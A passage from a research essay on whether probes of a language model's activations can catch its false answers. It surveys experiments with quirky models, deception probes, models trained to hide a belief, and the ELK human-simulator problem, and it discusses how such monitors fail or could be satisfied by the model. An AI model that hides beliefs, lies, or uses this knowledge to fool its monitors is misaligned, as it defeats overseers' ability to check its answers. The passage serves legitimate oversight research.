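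The two unsupervised methods, CCS and principal component analysis, were more predictable but performed worse. They rarely switched to following the model's output, and their performance on easy questions predicted their performance on hard ones well.

The unsupervised methods also did worse when given more data. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for principal component analysis. This happened even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true". One possible reason is that a mixture of prompts contains other prominent differences, such as the character's name, which these methods can pick up instead of truth. Whatever the cause, the result removes much of the appeal of doing without labels, which is that a method could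 in principle learn from questions people cannot answer.

Varying the wording of the questions also reduced the share recovered. In the main experiments, all questions in a set followed one template. When the researchers mixed at least ten templates on Mistral 7B, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41%. CCS dropped from 67% to about zero and principal component analysis from 59% to 6%, but logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", brought the average back to 61%. A supervisor could add such a question to real conversations, although the model would then be processing a different input from the one it originally answered.

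The best method also recovered less of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA (69%, compared with 76% on the same models). The difference is modest, but developers' post-training usually changes a model far more than these experiments did.

### Anomaly detection without a fixed name

Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector had an average AUROC of about 0.95 and was nearly perfect on the hemisphere and sentiment tasks and most of the arithmetic ones, but it may have been detecting the name "Bob".

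Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by giving the truthful role to 16 names and the untruthful role to 16 others. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the truthful names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. On Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only for modular addition and often made it much worse for other subjects. Across all subjects, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance between activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B.

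Detection still worked well for arithmetic. For sentiment, the average across detectors was 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama, even though the models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Some of the variation has other causes, since the proportions of true and false answers changed drastically between easy and hard questions in two of the sets.

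They also scored the detectors separately on questions where the truthful and untruthful characters agree. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the characters disagree for Mistral, and 0.75 and 0.71 for Llama. It was at least as good at flagging untruthful characters when their answers were right as when they were wrong. The detector seems to respond to a different way of answering, which is what anomaly detection is meant to find, but a supervisor would still have to investigate each flag to learn whether the answer was false.

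Using several detectors did not solve the problem. Two other detectors based on activations succeeded and failed in much the same places as the Mahalanobis detector; their AUROCs had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with its AUROCs. The correlation was only 0.60 for detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much changes to parts of the network would affect the answer. Still, simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

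### From AUROC to error correlation

The quirky-model experiments are good evidence that a model can give a false answer and still have a readable representation of the truth, but weaker evidence that this will happen when a model becomes untruthful in some other way. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to give false answers when the prompt contained a cue word, and also trained it on many examples of the same subject with a cue for truthful answers. Training without such cues would do less to make a model represent the true and false answers separately.

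In four of the sets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" A model that answers yes is accurately reporting Bob's mistake. A model might keep the truth separate from another person's opinion more easily than from a false claim of its own. The remaining sets have this problem less directly, if at all, because they only put the character's name before the question or answer.

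The decorrelation claim also concerns which questions a probe gets wrong, but the main results do not measure this. Suppose the model's answers in Bob's prompts are wrong on half of the hard questions, as the floor of 0.53 roughly suggests. Suppose also that a probe gives only yes-or-no verdicts and is right 79% of the time, and that half the correct answers are "yes". Its AUROC is then 0.79 whichever questions it gets wrong, but its usefulness depends considerably on which ones they are.

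| Where the probe's errors fall | AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Right answers disputed | Error correlation *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the model is right | 0.79 | 100% | 42% | −0.52 |
| Evenly across all questions | 0.79 | 79% | 21% | 0 |
| Only where the model is wrong | 0.79 | 58% | 0% | 0.52 |

Mallen and colleagues came closer to the right measurement when they moved probes between Alice and Bob without changing the difficulty. In those experiments, they also calculated the AUROC on only the questions where the two characters disagree. A probe that reproduced Bob's answers would score near zero on these questions, but the probes' outputs tended to match Alice's answers. This rules out the worst case, but it doesn't show how many of Bob's errors a supervisor would catch at a threshold chosen in advance.

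To measure that, researchers could set the threshold on easy questions and then record, for each hard question, whether the probe is right and whether the model's answer is right. This would give the correlation between the probe's errors and the model's and, more usefully, the share of the model's wrong answers that the probe catches. They should calculate this share separately for ordinary mistakes and for answers that follow the false rule. Mallen and colleagues released their models and data, so researchers would not need to train new models.

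In these experiments, Bob's rule represents the errors of both human annotators and the model, so comparing the probe with people would require new data. Researchers would need to have people answer the same hard questions without help, then check whether the probe is wrong on the questions people got wrong.

### Common misconceptions and ordinary questions

Models can repeat popular misconceptions without anyone training a false rule into them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared internal readings with output-based methods on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions by Lin and colleagues. They gave each model a question with an answer already attached and tried to determine whether the answer was correct. Linear probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

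On four of the models, three methods that use only the output scored between 0.44 and 0.64, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The first method uses the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The second measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The third, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

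The advantage nearly disappeared on ordinary questions. The table gives AUROCs for one model, Qwen2-7B. The internal reading here classifies an answer by whether its activations are closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

| Questions | Asking the model whether the answer is correct | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
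| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The decorrelation claim requires this pattern, in which the internal reading still works when the model's own assessment is useless, though it adds little when that assessment is reliable.

The size of the gap is less certain. Qwen2-7B scored 0.64 for judging its own answers on TruthfulQA in the comparison of four models but 0.48 in the table above, so the result probably depends on details such as how the researchers asked. The probes also had an advantage because, unlike the output-based methods, they trained on labelled misconceptions from the same benchmark. That can't explain the whole gap, because CCS, which learns its direction without correctness labels, scored 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, though only 0.54 and 0.61 on two much smaller GPT-2 models.

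A supervisor could not label misconceptions they share, so they would have to train the probe on other questions. Cho and colleagues found that probes often fail when the kind of question changes. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a set of questions with source passages, six such probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so most of them ranked answers backwards. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but the HaluEval direction was nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA one.

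Training on several sets together raised the average on a held-out set to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. These averages cover the three ordinary sets. Training on ordinary questions and testing on misconceptions would match the supervisor's problem more closely.

Supplying the answers also makes the task easier to study but less realistic. A model may process its own false answers differently from those it is given. Cho and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to answers that models write freely.

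### What internal access adds to a reader of text

A supervisor may be able to detect some falsehoods from a model's reply alone, so access to its activations is useful only for what it adds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by giving small neural networks increasing amounts of information about the same replies and having them tell lies from honest answers. The replies came from four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly.

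With only the text of the question and reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for the Mistral model to 0.91 for the Gemma model. Full access to the output probabilities and selected layers added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. For most models, nearly all the benefit came from the first layer added, the one closest to the output. More examples only partly made up for a lack of access. On average, 3,000 examples without layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 examples with one layer gave 0.92.

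These figures probably overstate what access to the model's activations would add to a good human or AI judge. The networks had at most about 30,000 parameters and received the text as compressed word counts, so they could not reason about whether a reply was true. The activations may also have revealed the instruction to deceive, which the researchers withheld from the text reader but left in the model's input when they recorded the activations.

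The benefit was less dependable for other kinds of lie. With full access and all the training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on new kinds. In one test, models chose a wrong answer because a correct one might help someone do harm. The networks with full access did no better than guessing on the Llama and Mistral models in that test, and networks given only the text and output probabilities did best. Access to activations had given the networks more ways to learn features specific to the original lies.

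*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a much stronger reader of text. GPT-5.5 Pro was given the model's reply and its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before answering. The paper compared this judge with two activation probes and with a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities on unrelated follow-up questions. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all instructed to lie, the four methods tended to work better on more capable models.

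They then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter models to hide a belief. One version hid the belief that the user was female. It used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers used only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.82 on these models. A standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models. The other probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and the classifier based on output probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

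Cooney and colleagues warn that the judge's lead is partly an artefact of how they selected examples. They chose ones in which the reasoning showed the belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. If a model kept its reasons out of the text, the judge would lose its main evidence. The comparison still shows that access to activations is not automatically better than access to text, particularly when the text includes an honest account of the model's reasoning.

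It also shows that AUROC can overstate how well a probe detects lies. On the trained models, both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the standard probe was hardly better than guessing. The researchers found a related problem in earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After the researchers corrected how the code set the threshold, the figure was 73.2%.

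Part of the fall in performance seems to come from training and part from the kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues gave models the secret about the user's gender through instructions instead of training, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training may have caused its lower score on the trained versions. The standard probe was close to chance in both cases, probably because it could not detect this kind of lie.

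The average scores do not show whether the probes caught lies that the judge missed. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the better probe might flag mostly lies that the judge also caught, or it might flag many that the judge missed. Researchers would have to compare the probe and the judge on individual replies to find out.

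## Whether a probe reports the model's knowledge or a human's opinion

Researchers can label a probe's training data correctly if they choose questions whose answers they already know, but a supervisor of a superhuman model has only labels that people believe to be correct. A probe that fits those labels may detect the model's representation of what is true or of what people would conclude. If it detects what people would conclude, it will repeat the mistakes of the human judges it was supposed to check.

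### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe both possibilities for the reporter, the network that answers questions about the diamond in the SmartVault. To make them precise, they assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, and it can be used to infer unknown variables from known ones. The two nets can have different variables. The human's might include "where the diamond is", with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

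A direct translator calculates the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks whether the diamond is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
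| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after doctoring the camera | None, or "safe" by mistake | Stolen | Safe |

A linear probe can act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed what a person would conclude and stored the result in its activations. Training a model to predict human text encourages this. In 2022, Burns guessed that the language models of the time might represent roughly what a person would call true, without a separate representation of their own view. He expected superhuman models to have both. If he was right, experiments on weaker models cannot fully test which of the two a probe will find in a superhuman model.

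The quirky-model experiments do not settle the question either. Their labels contradicted Bob's rule on some easy questions, so a probe that followed his rule would have done badly in training, whereas a probe that follows human opinion fits every label people supply.

### Why training may favour the simulator

Because people produce the labels, the most accurate way to predict the labels is to simulate a person. Suppose a trick fools the annotators in one scene out of a hundred. The human simulator predicts their wrong label for that scene, while training penalizes the direct translator for giving the right answer.

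Collecting more labels of the same quality makes this worse. Suppose the translator gives each of its answers a probability of 99%, which is how often the labels agree with it. Its average loss per label, in bits, is then

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081,

while a perfect simulator has no loss. The difference adds up to about 808 bits over 10,000 labels and 80,800 over a million. A training method that also rewards simplicity might still choose the translator if it is much the simpler of the two. But that advantage is fixed, while the cost of contradicting wrong labels grows with the size of the dataset.

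Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the effect of labelling errors, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and rechecking labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. But a reporter that states what the model knows and one that predicts what a human would say would fit even perfect labels equally well.

Preferring the simpler of the two does not reliably break the tie in the translator's favour. A translator needs only the correspondence between human concepts and the predictor's variables, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the human model stays the same size however capable the predictor becomes, while translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for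 instance, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to diamonds. The predictor may also already contain a model of human behaviour, which the simulator could reuse.

If truth and human opinion each have their own direction in the model's activations, the linear probes for them are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favor either one.

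### Requiring continuous answers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make training produce the translator. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly.

A robber could steal the diamond behind a screen that displays the undisturbed room. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and on each later attempt it takes half as long as before. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a person watching sees nothing wrong. The events of the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and so are the translator's answers, but the simulator's answers jump from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change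 only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" is a small change to the list, but it can reverse the list's meaning. A translator's answers would then have to change sharply, and the simulator's might change more smoothly, in which case the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

That is enough for the Alignment Research Center to reject the proposal as a general solution. A supervisor who only needs to improve on human judgment could still try it, but would need evidence that small changes in their own model's activations correspond to small changes in the world.

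### Burns's proposal to list the candidates

Burns was more optimistic about real models. He accepted that his method might find what people would say instead of the model's own belief, but he thought researchers could tell the two apart, for four reasons:

1. A model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that behave logically in the way truth does. It is often useful to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it. It is rarely useful to represent whether Bill Gates would accept it, unless the prompt mentions him.
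2. Researchers can list these features. After finding one, they can search for another that is also logically consistent but uncorrelated with the first, and repeat.
3. One of the features on the list is the model's own belief.
4. A few more bits of information are enough to identify it.

Choosing among *n* features takes log₂ *n* bits, so one bit is enough for two features and three bits for eight. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that needing even ten, enough for 1,024 features, would probably not be very different.

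These bits cannot come from ordinary human labels, because a label eliminates the features that disagree with people, so the feature for "what people would say" always survives. The bits also have to be reliable. If each one comes from an independent test that is right 95% of the time, ten tests will all be right only about 60% of the time.

Burns proposed a test for the simplest case, in which one feature represents human opinion and another represents the model's belief. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct answers, only to ask questions that a superhuman model can answer but people cannot. The human feature should give "true" a probability near 50%, because people do not know, while the model's feature should be confident that the answer is true or false. The researcher can then use the confident feature on other questions.

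This test relies on people being unsure, so it could fail because people are often confident and wrong. Someone watching doctored footage of the diamond has no doubt that it is safe, so the feature for human opinion and the feature for the model's knowledge would both indicate high confidence. The researcher can avoid such cases by using questions that people admit they cannot answer, but the test then works only if the model represents human opinion in the same way on those questions as on ones where people are mistaken.

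The test also assumes that the confident feature represents the model's own beliefs. A political party or a religious sect may have firm views on questions that nobody can settle, and if the model represents those views, they will pass the test too. If the model doesn't know the answers either, its own beliefs will be uncertain, and the test will select the feature on the list that represents the most dogmatic views.

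Burns recognised that a model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, possibly with as much confidence as its own beliefs. He sketched a separate test for that case.

A supervisor could avoid choosing a feature by flagging an answer whenever any feature on the list marks it as false. This would catch every answer that the model's own belief marks as false, but it could also flag many true answers. If the list contains the model's belief and seven other features, and each of those seven independently marks 10% of true answers as false, the supervisor would flag 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of the true answers.

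### Logical consistency does not single out truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that logical consistency does not narrow the search for a model's knowledge at all. They proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can perfectly satisfy the conditions of contrast-consistent search (CCS).

Let *h* be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it contains an odd number. A probe could give the "Yes" version of each question the probability *h* and the "No" version 1 − *h*. Its CCS loss is

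[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. The number of letters has nothing to do with the answer, but the loss cannot distinguish this probe from one that reports the truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any property, there is another probe with the same loss whose verdicts follow that property. To construct it, replace each probability *p* with 1 − *p* on every question where the original verdict differs from the desired one. (This theorem uses a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically.)

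The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A model probably doesn't represent, for example, whether a question has an even number of letters. The theorems do show that the loss alone gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. Whether it does depends on which features are prominent in the activations and easy for the method to find.

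Farquhar and colleagues then tested the methods on film reviews, trying to read from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Principal component analysis (PCA) and a clustering method mostly detected the added word, as did many of the CCS probes.

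Adding a random opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it's positive", had a similar result. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

In a third experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but not her view of the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes classified texts about companies as Alice would have. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods usually gave the right answer.

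These experiments do not prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review test, a probe might just detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the model's activations still contained information about the right answer. The unsupervised methods missed it because another feature was more prominent.

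The paper also disputes Burns's claim that truth-like features are few. It argues that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and many famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs could be logically consistent. However, Burns's claim concerns what a model represents in most contexts, and every experiment with Alice mentioned her in the prompt. Counting the consistent features in prompts that name nobody would be a better test.

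### Three challenges for methods without trusted labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a supervisor would be more likely to meet than random words or invented characters. The team came from MATS, a research training programme, and from Anthropic, including its fellowship programme. They tested unsupervised methods and "easy-to-hard" methods, which learn from labelled easy examples, on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

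The methods included CCS, PCA, a supervised probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and bootstrapped prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels examples over several rounds, with its own earlier labels included in the prompt. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers used correct answers to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe.

**Features more prominent than truth.** In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the final answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than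 2. The professor's opinion was probably more prominent in the activations than the style changes.

The researchers also used LIAR, a set of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the PCA ensembles described below matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods tended to detect whether a comment was toxic even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit.

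Supervisors often look for rare failures, so nearly all their unlabelled examples may be harmless. In the second test, the methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. The training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, and the imbalance could not affect it because it never used the unbalanced data.

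Even the 0.87 should be treated with some caution, because authorship may have helped to separate the safe sequences from the malicious ones. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones. The methods also did fairly poorly on balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to prominent features such as length in their blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), although the paper describes the safe and malicious sequences as similar in length.

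On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. The researchers had expected both kinds of imbalance to hurt performance, because subtracting the average activations should remove most of the information about truth in either case.

**Questions with no knowable answer.** The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. The researchers measured this by

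relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where *G* are the scores for mathematics, *P* those for politics, and μ_G and μ_P their averages. If the averages are equal and the mathematics scores are spread three times as widely, relative confidence is 90%. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the mathematics and political scores have the same average, 60% means the mathematics scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. Some methods did badly because they had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which makes the averages differ. Others were overconfident. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

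This is also a reason for caution about Burns's test, which relies on a feature being uncertain when there is no known answer. The experiment did not test his proposal directly, since value judgments differ from factual questions that people cannot answer. But it shows that a probe's confidence can be a poor indicator of whether a question has a factual answer.

### Two attempts to combine methods

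Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. The first was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on labels for the easy ones. They hoped that CCS would find features relevant to the hard questions and that the labels would rule out the wrong features.

The second approach combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main directions from PCA. One version added the probes one at a time and reversed any whose answers differed from the group's on more than half of the examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled questions. A majority vote will favour the professor's opinion if that is what most of the probes detect.

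The PCA ensembles avoided the political feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature on the news comments. No method the researchers tested was reliable on all three challenges. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and the Llama models they used are now much less capable than the best current models. A more capable model might represent truth more prominently, but it might do the same for the opinions of the people whose text it predicts.

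### Why a failure would go unnoticed

Researchers could see these failures because they had the right answers. A supervisor needs such methods most when nobody has the answers, and the other available checks can all give false reassurance. A human simulator passes a test on questions that people can label. A probe for an irrelevant feature can have a perfect CCS loss. If the check is agreement with human experts, a probe that copies their mistakes will score higher than an accurate one.

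Checking one unsupervised method against another doesn't help much either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Both may have detected the same prominent feature, whether or not that feature was truth.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who wants to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. A probe that reports human opinion would find no crimes, but so would a good probe if there were none. The supervisor might discover that the probe had missed crimes only after serious harm. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the problems expected in real use, instead of relying on standard benchmarks.

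Researchers can also create cases where one person knows the truth and others do not. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one that the observers overlook. A reporter that simulates the observers will then answer wrongly and fail the test.

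A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, will pass the test but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Labels that correct popular misconceptions have the same limit, because they can rule out a probe for popular opinion but not one for the best expert opinion.

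## Which kinds of misalignment leave the internal representation intact

A probe trained on perfectly correct labels will still miss some false answers. Training can make a model answer falsely by changing only its output, in which case a probe may still recover the truth. But training can also change what the model represents as true, and then the probe will give the same false answer.

### Six conditions for a correct reading

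A supervisor can expect a probe to be right when the model's answer is wrong only if six conditions hold.

1. The model has worked out the truth. A probe can't recover a fact that the network never computed.
2. The model represents the truth in a form the probe can read. For a linear probe, this means a direction that keeps its meaning from one question to the next. A model could hold all the relevant facts without ever combining them into a verdict on the claim.
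3. The cause of the false answer acts after that representation. If it acts earlier, the activations contain the same error as the answer.
4. The probe's labels do not share the error. Otherwise the probe may learn the human opinion it was meant to check.
5. The probe carries over to contexts in which the model answers falsely. A direction that separates true from false where the model answers truthfully may do nothing elsewhere, or rank claims backwards.
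6. Neither the model nor its training acts to satisfy the probe. Pressure on a model to satisfy a reader can make the reading uninformative.

The six conditions are hard to meet together. If each held for 90% of a model's false answers, independently of the others, all six would hold for only about 53% of them (0.9⁶).

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. If the model has no readable representation of truth at all, the probe will do badly even on questions with known answers, and the supervisor can discard it. If the labels share an error, or whatever causes the misalignment acts before the representation forms, the probe can do well on those questions and then confirm the model's false answers on questions whose answers are unknown.

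The table applies the conditions to five sources of false answers. The last column gives predictions because few experiments have measured the error correlation itself.

| Source of the false answer | Where it enters | What is most likely to fail | Expected error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human error | The choice of answer, if the model also represents the truth | Labels share the error | Low with correct labels, high if annotators hold the same misconception |
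| Training for approval | Mostly the choice of answer | Probe does not carry over | Low for a probe trained on such cases, higher for one trained on ordinary facts |
| Deliberate deception | After the model has worked out what to hide | Probe does not carry over, or the model acts to satisfy it | Low for familiar kinds of lie, unpredictable otherwise |
| A belief that training has changed | The representation itself | Cause acts too early | As high as the error rates allow |
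| A truth never computed, or held in concepts people lack | Before any readable representation | Nothing for the probe to read | Near zero if the probe guesses, high if it reads what sounds plausible |

### Imitated human error

The quirky models are an instance of imitated error, and probes on them mostly stayed right while the answers went wrong.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied imitation by applying truth probes to models playing historical characters. A model that normally states that the Earth orbits the Sun will assert the opposite when playing Aristotle. Prompting, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on the character's statements all changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented truth.

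However, imitation does not always leave the internal representation of truth intact. If nearly every text repeats a misconception, the model may come to represent it as true, and a supervisor can't tell from the answer alone whether this has happened.

Labels are the other weak point. These errors come from humans, so annotators are more likely to share them than almost any other kind of error.

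### What post-training does to the representation of truth

Training for approval happens after pretraining, so its effect on a probe depends on what post-training changes inside the model. The findings of three papers seem to differ on this.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained Llama and Mistral models with their post-trained versions. They used simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in, and put four labelled examples in the prompt so that the model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They calculated a difference-in-means direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

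On the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the direction from the pretrained model was about as accurate as the model's own, ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better depending on the test set. The two directions were also about equally effective at flipping the model's answers when added to its activations.

The same approach found that post-training changed the direction for refusing requests. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse all requests in a sample of 100 harmless ones, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Since the method can detect a change, the stability it found in the truth direction is unlikely to be an artefact.

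But the models in this experiment were taking a quiz in which they had no reason to answer falsely. The result supports using a probe from the pretrained model on the post-trained one for plain facts. The experiment did not test whether the probe works when post-training has caused the model to answer falsely.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six pretrained models and their post-trained versions, comparing probes with the models' own answers. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock reports results as *d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUROC), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The table shows the results converted back to AUROC for two of the models, before and after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training.

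| How well each separates true from false negated statements | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The top row shows that the truth was perfectly readable throughout. The pretrained models failed to use it, and fine-tuning repaired their answers.

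The middle row matters more to a supervisor, who has to train a probe on easy cases. In the pretrained models, the probe trained on simple statements ranked the negated ones backwards, probably because it detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". So did Apertus's answers. Laubrock did not test whether the answers and this probe erred on the same statements, but a supervisor comparing the two could easily have found them agreeing on falsehoods, even though the truth could be read along another direction.

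In a second test, the models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two with a median AUROC of 0.83 even on chat messages cut to 25 words, but the models' answers were often at or below chance. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons.

To locate the effect of fine-tuning in two models, Laubrock swapped activations between each model's pretrained and fine-tuned versions. Halfway up the network, swapping the activations of the text barely changed the judgment, while swapping those of the question and answer cue after the text transferred the difference between the versions. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed how the model used its representation of the text. There were exceptions lower in the network. For negated statements in OLMo 2, swapping only the statement's activations at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement,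 so fine-tuning had also changed the representation of those statements.

### When the probe and the model learn the same rule

Laubrock then added about 2,000 news texts, all correctly labelled as human or AI, to OLMo 2's training data. The model's answers became nearly perfect on new texts of the same kind and much better on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On the chat messages, however, their AUROC fell to 0.34, compared with 0.51 for a model fine-tuned without these examples. A probe trained on the chat messages still reached 0.82, so the model had not lost the information.

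The features that mark AI writing in news apparently mark human writing in chat. A probe trained on the original model's activations on similar news texts made the same mistake and scored 0.38 on the chat messages. Its scores on individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on news, compared with 0.04 when the training examples had random labels.

If this generalises, a supervisor who trains both the model and the probe on questions that people can check should expect the two to go wrong together on questions they can't check. Every label in the experiment was correct, so better annotators would not have helped. The experiment used only one model, and authorship may behave differently from truth, but the same design would work for factual questions.

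### Answers shaped by approval

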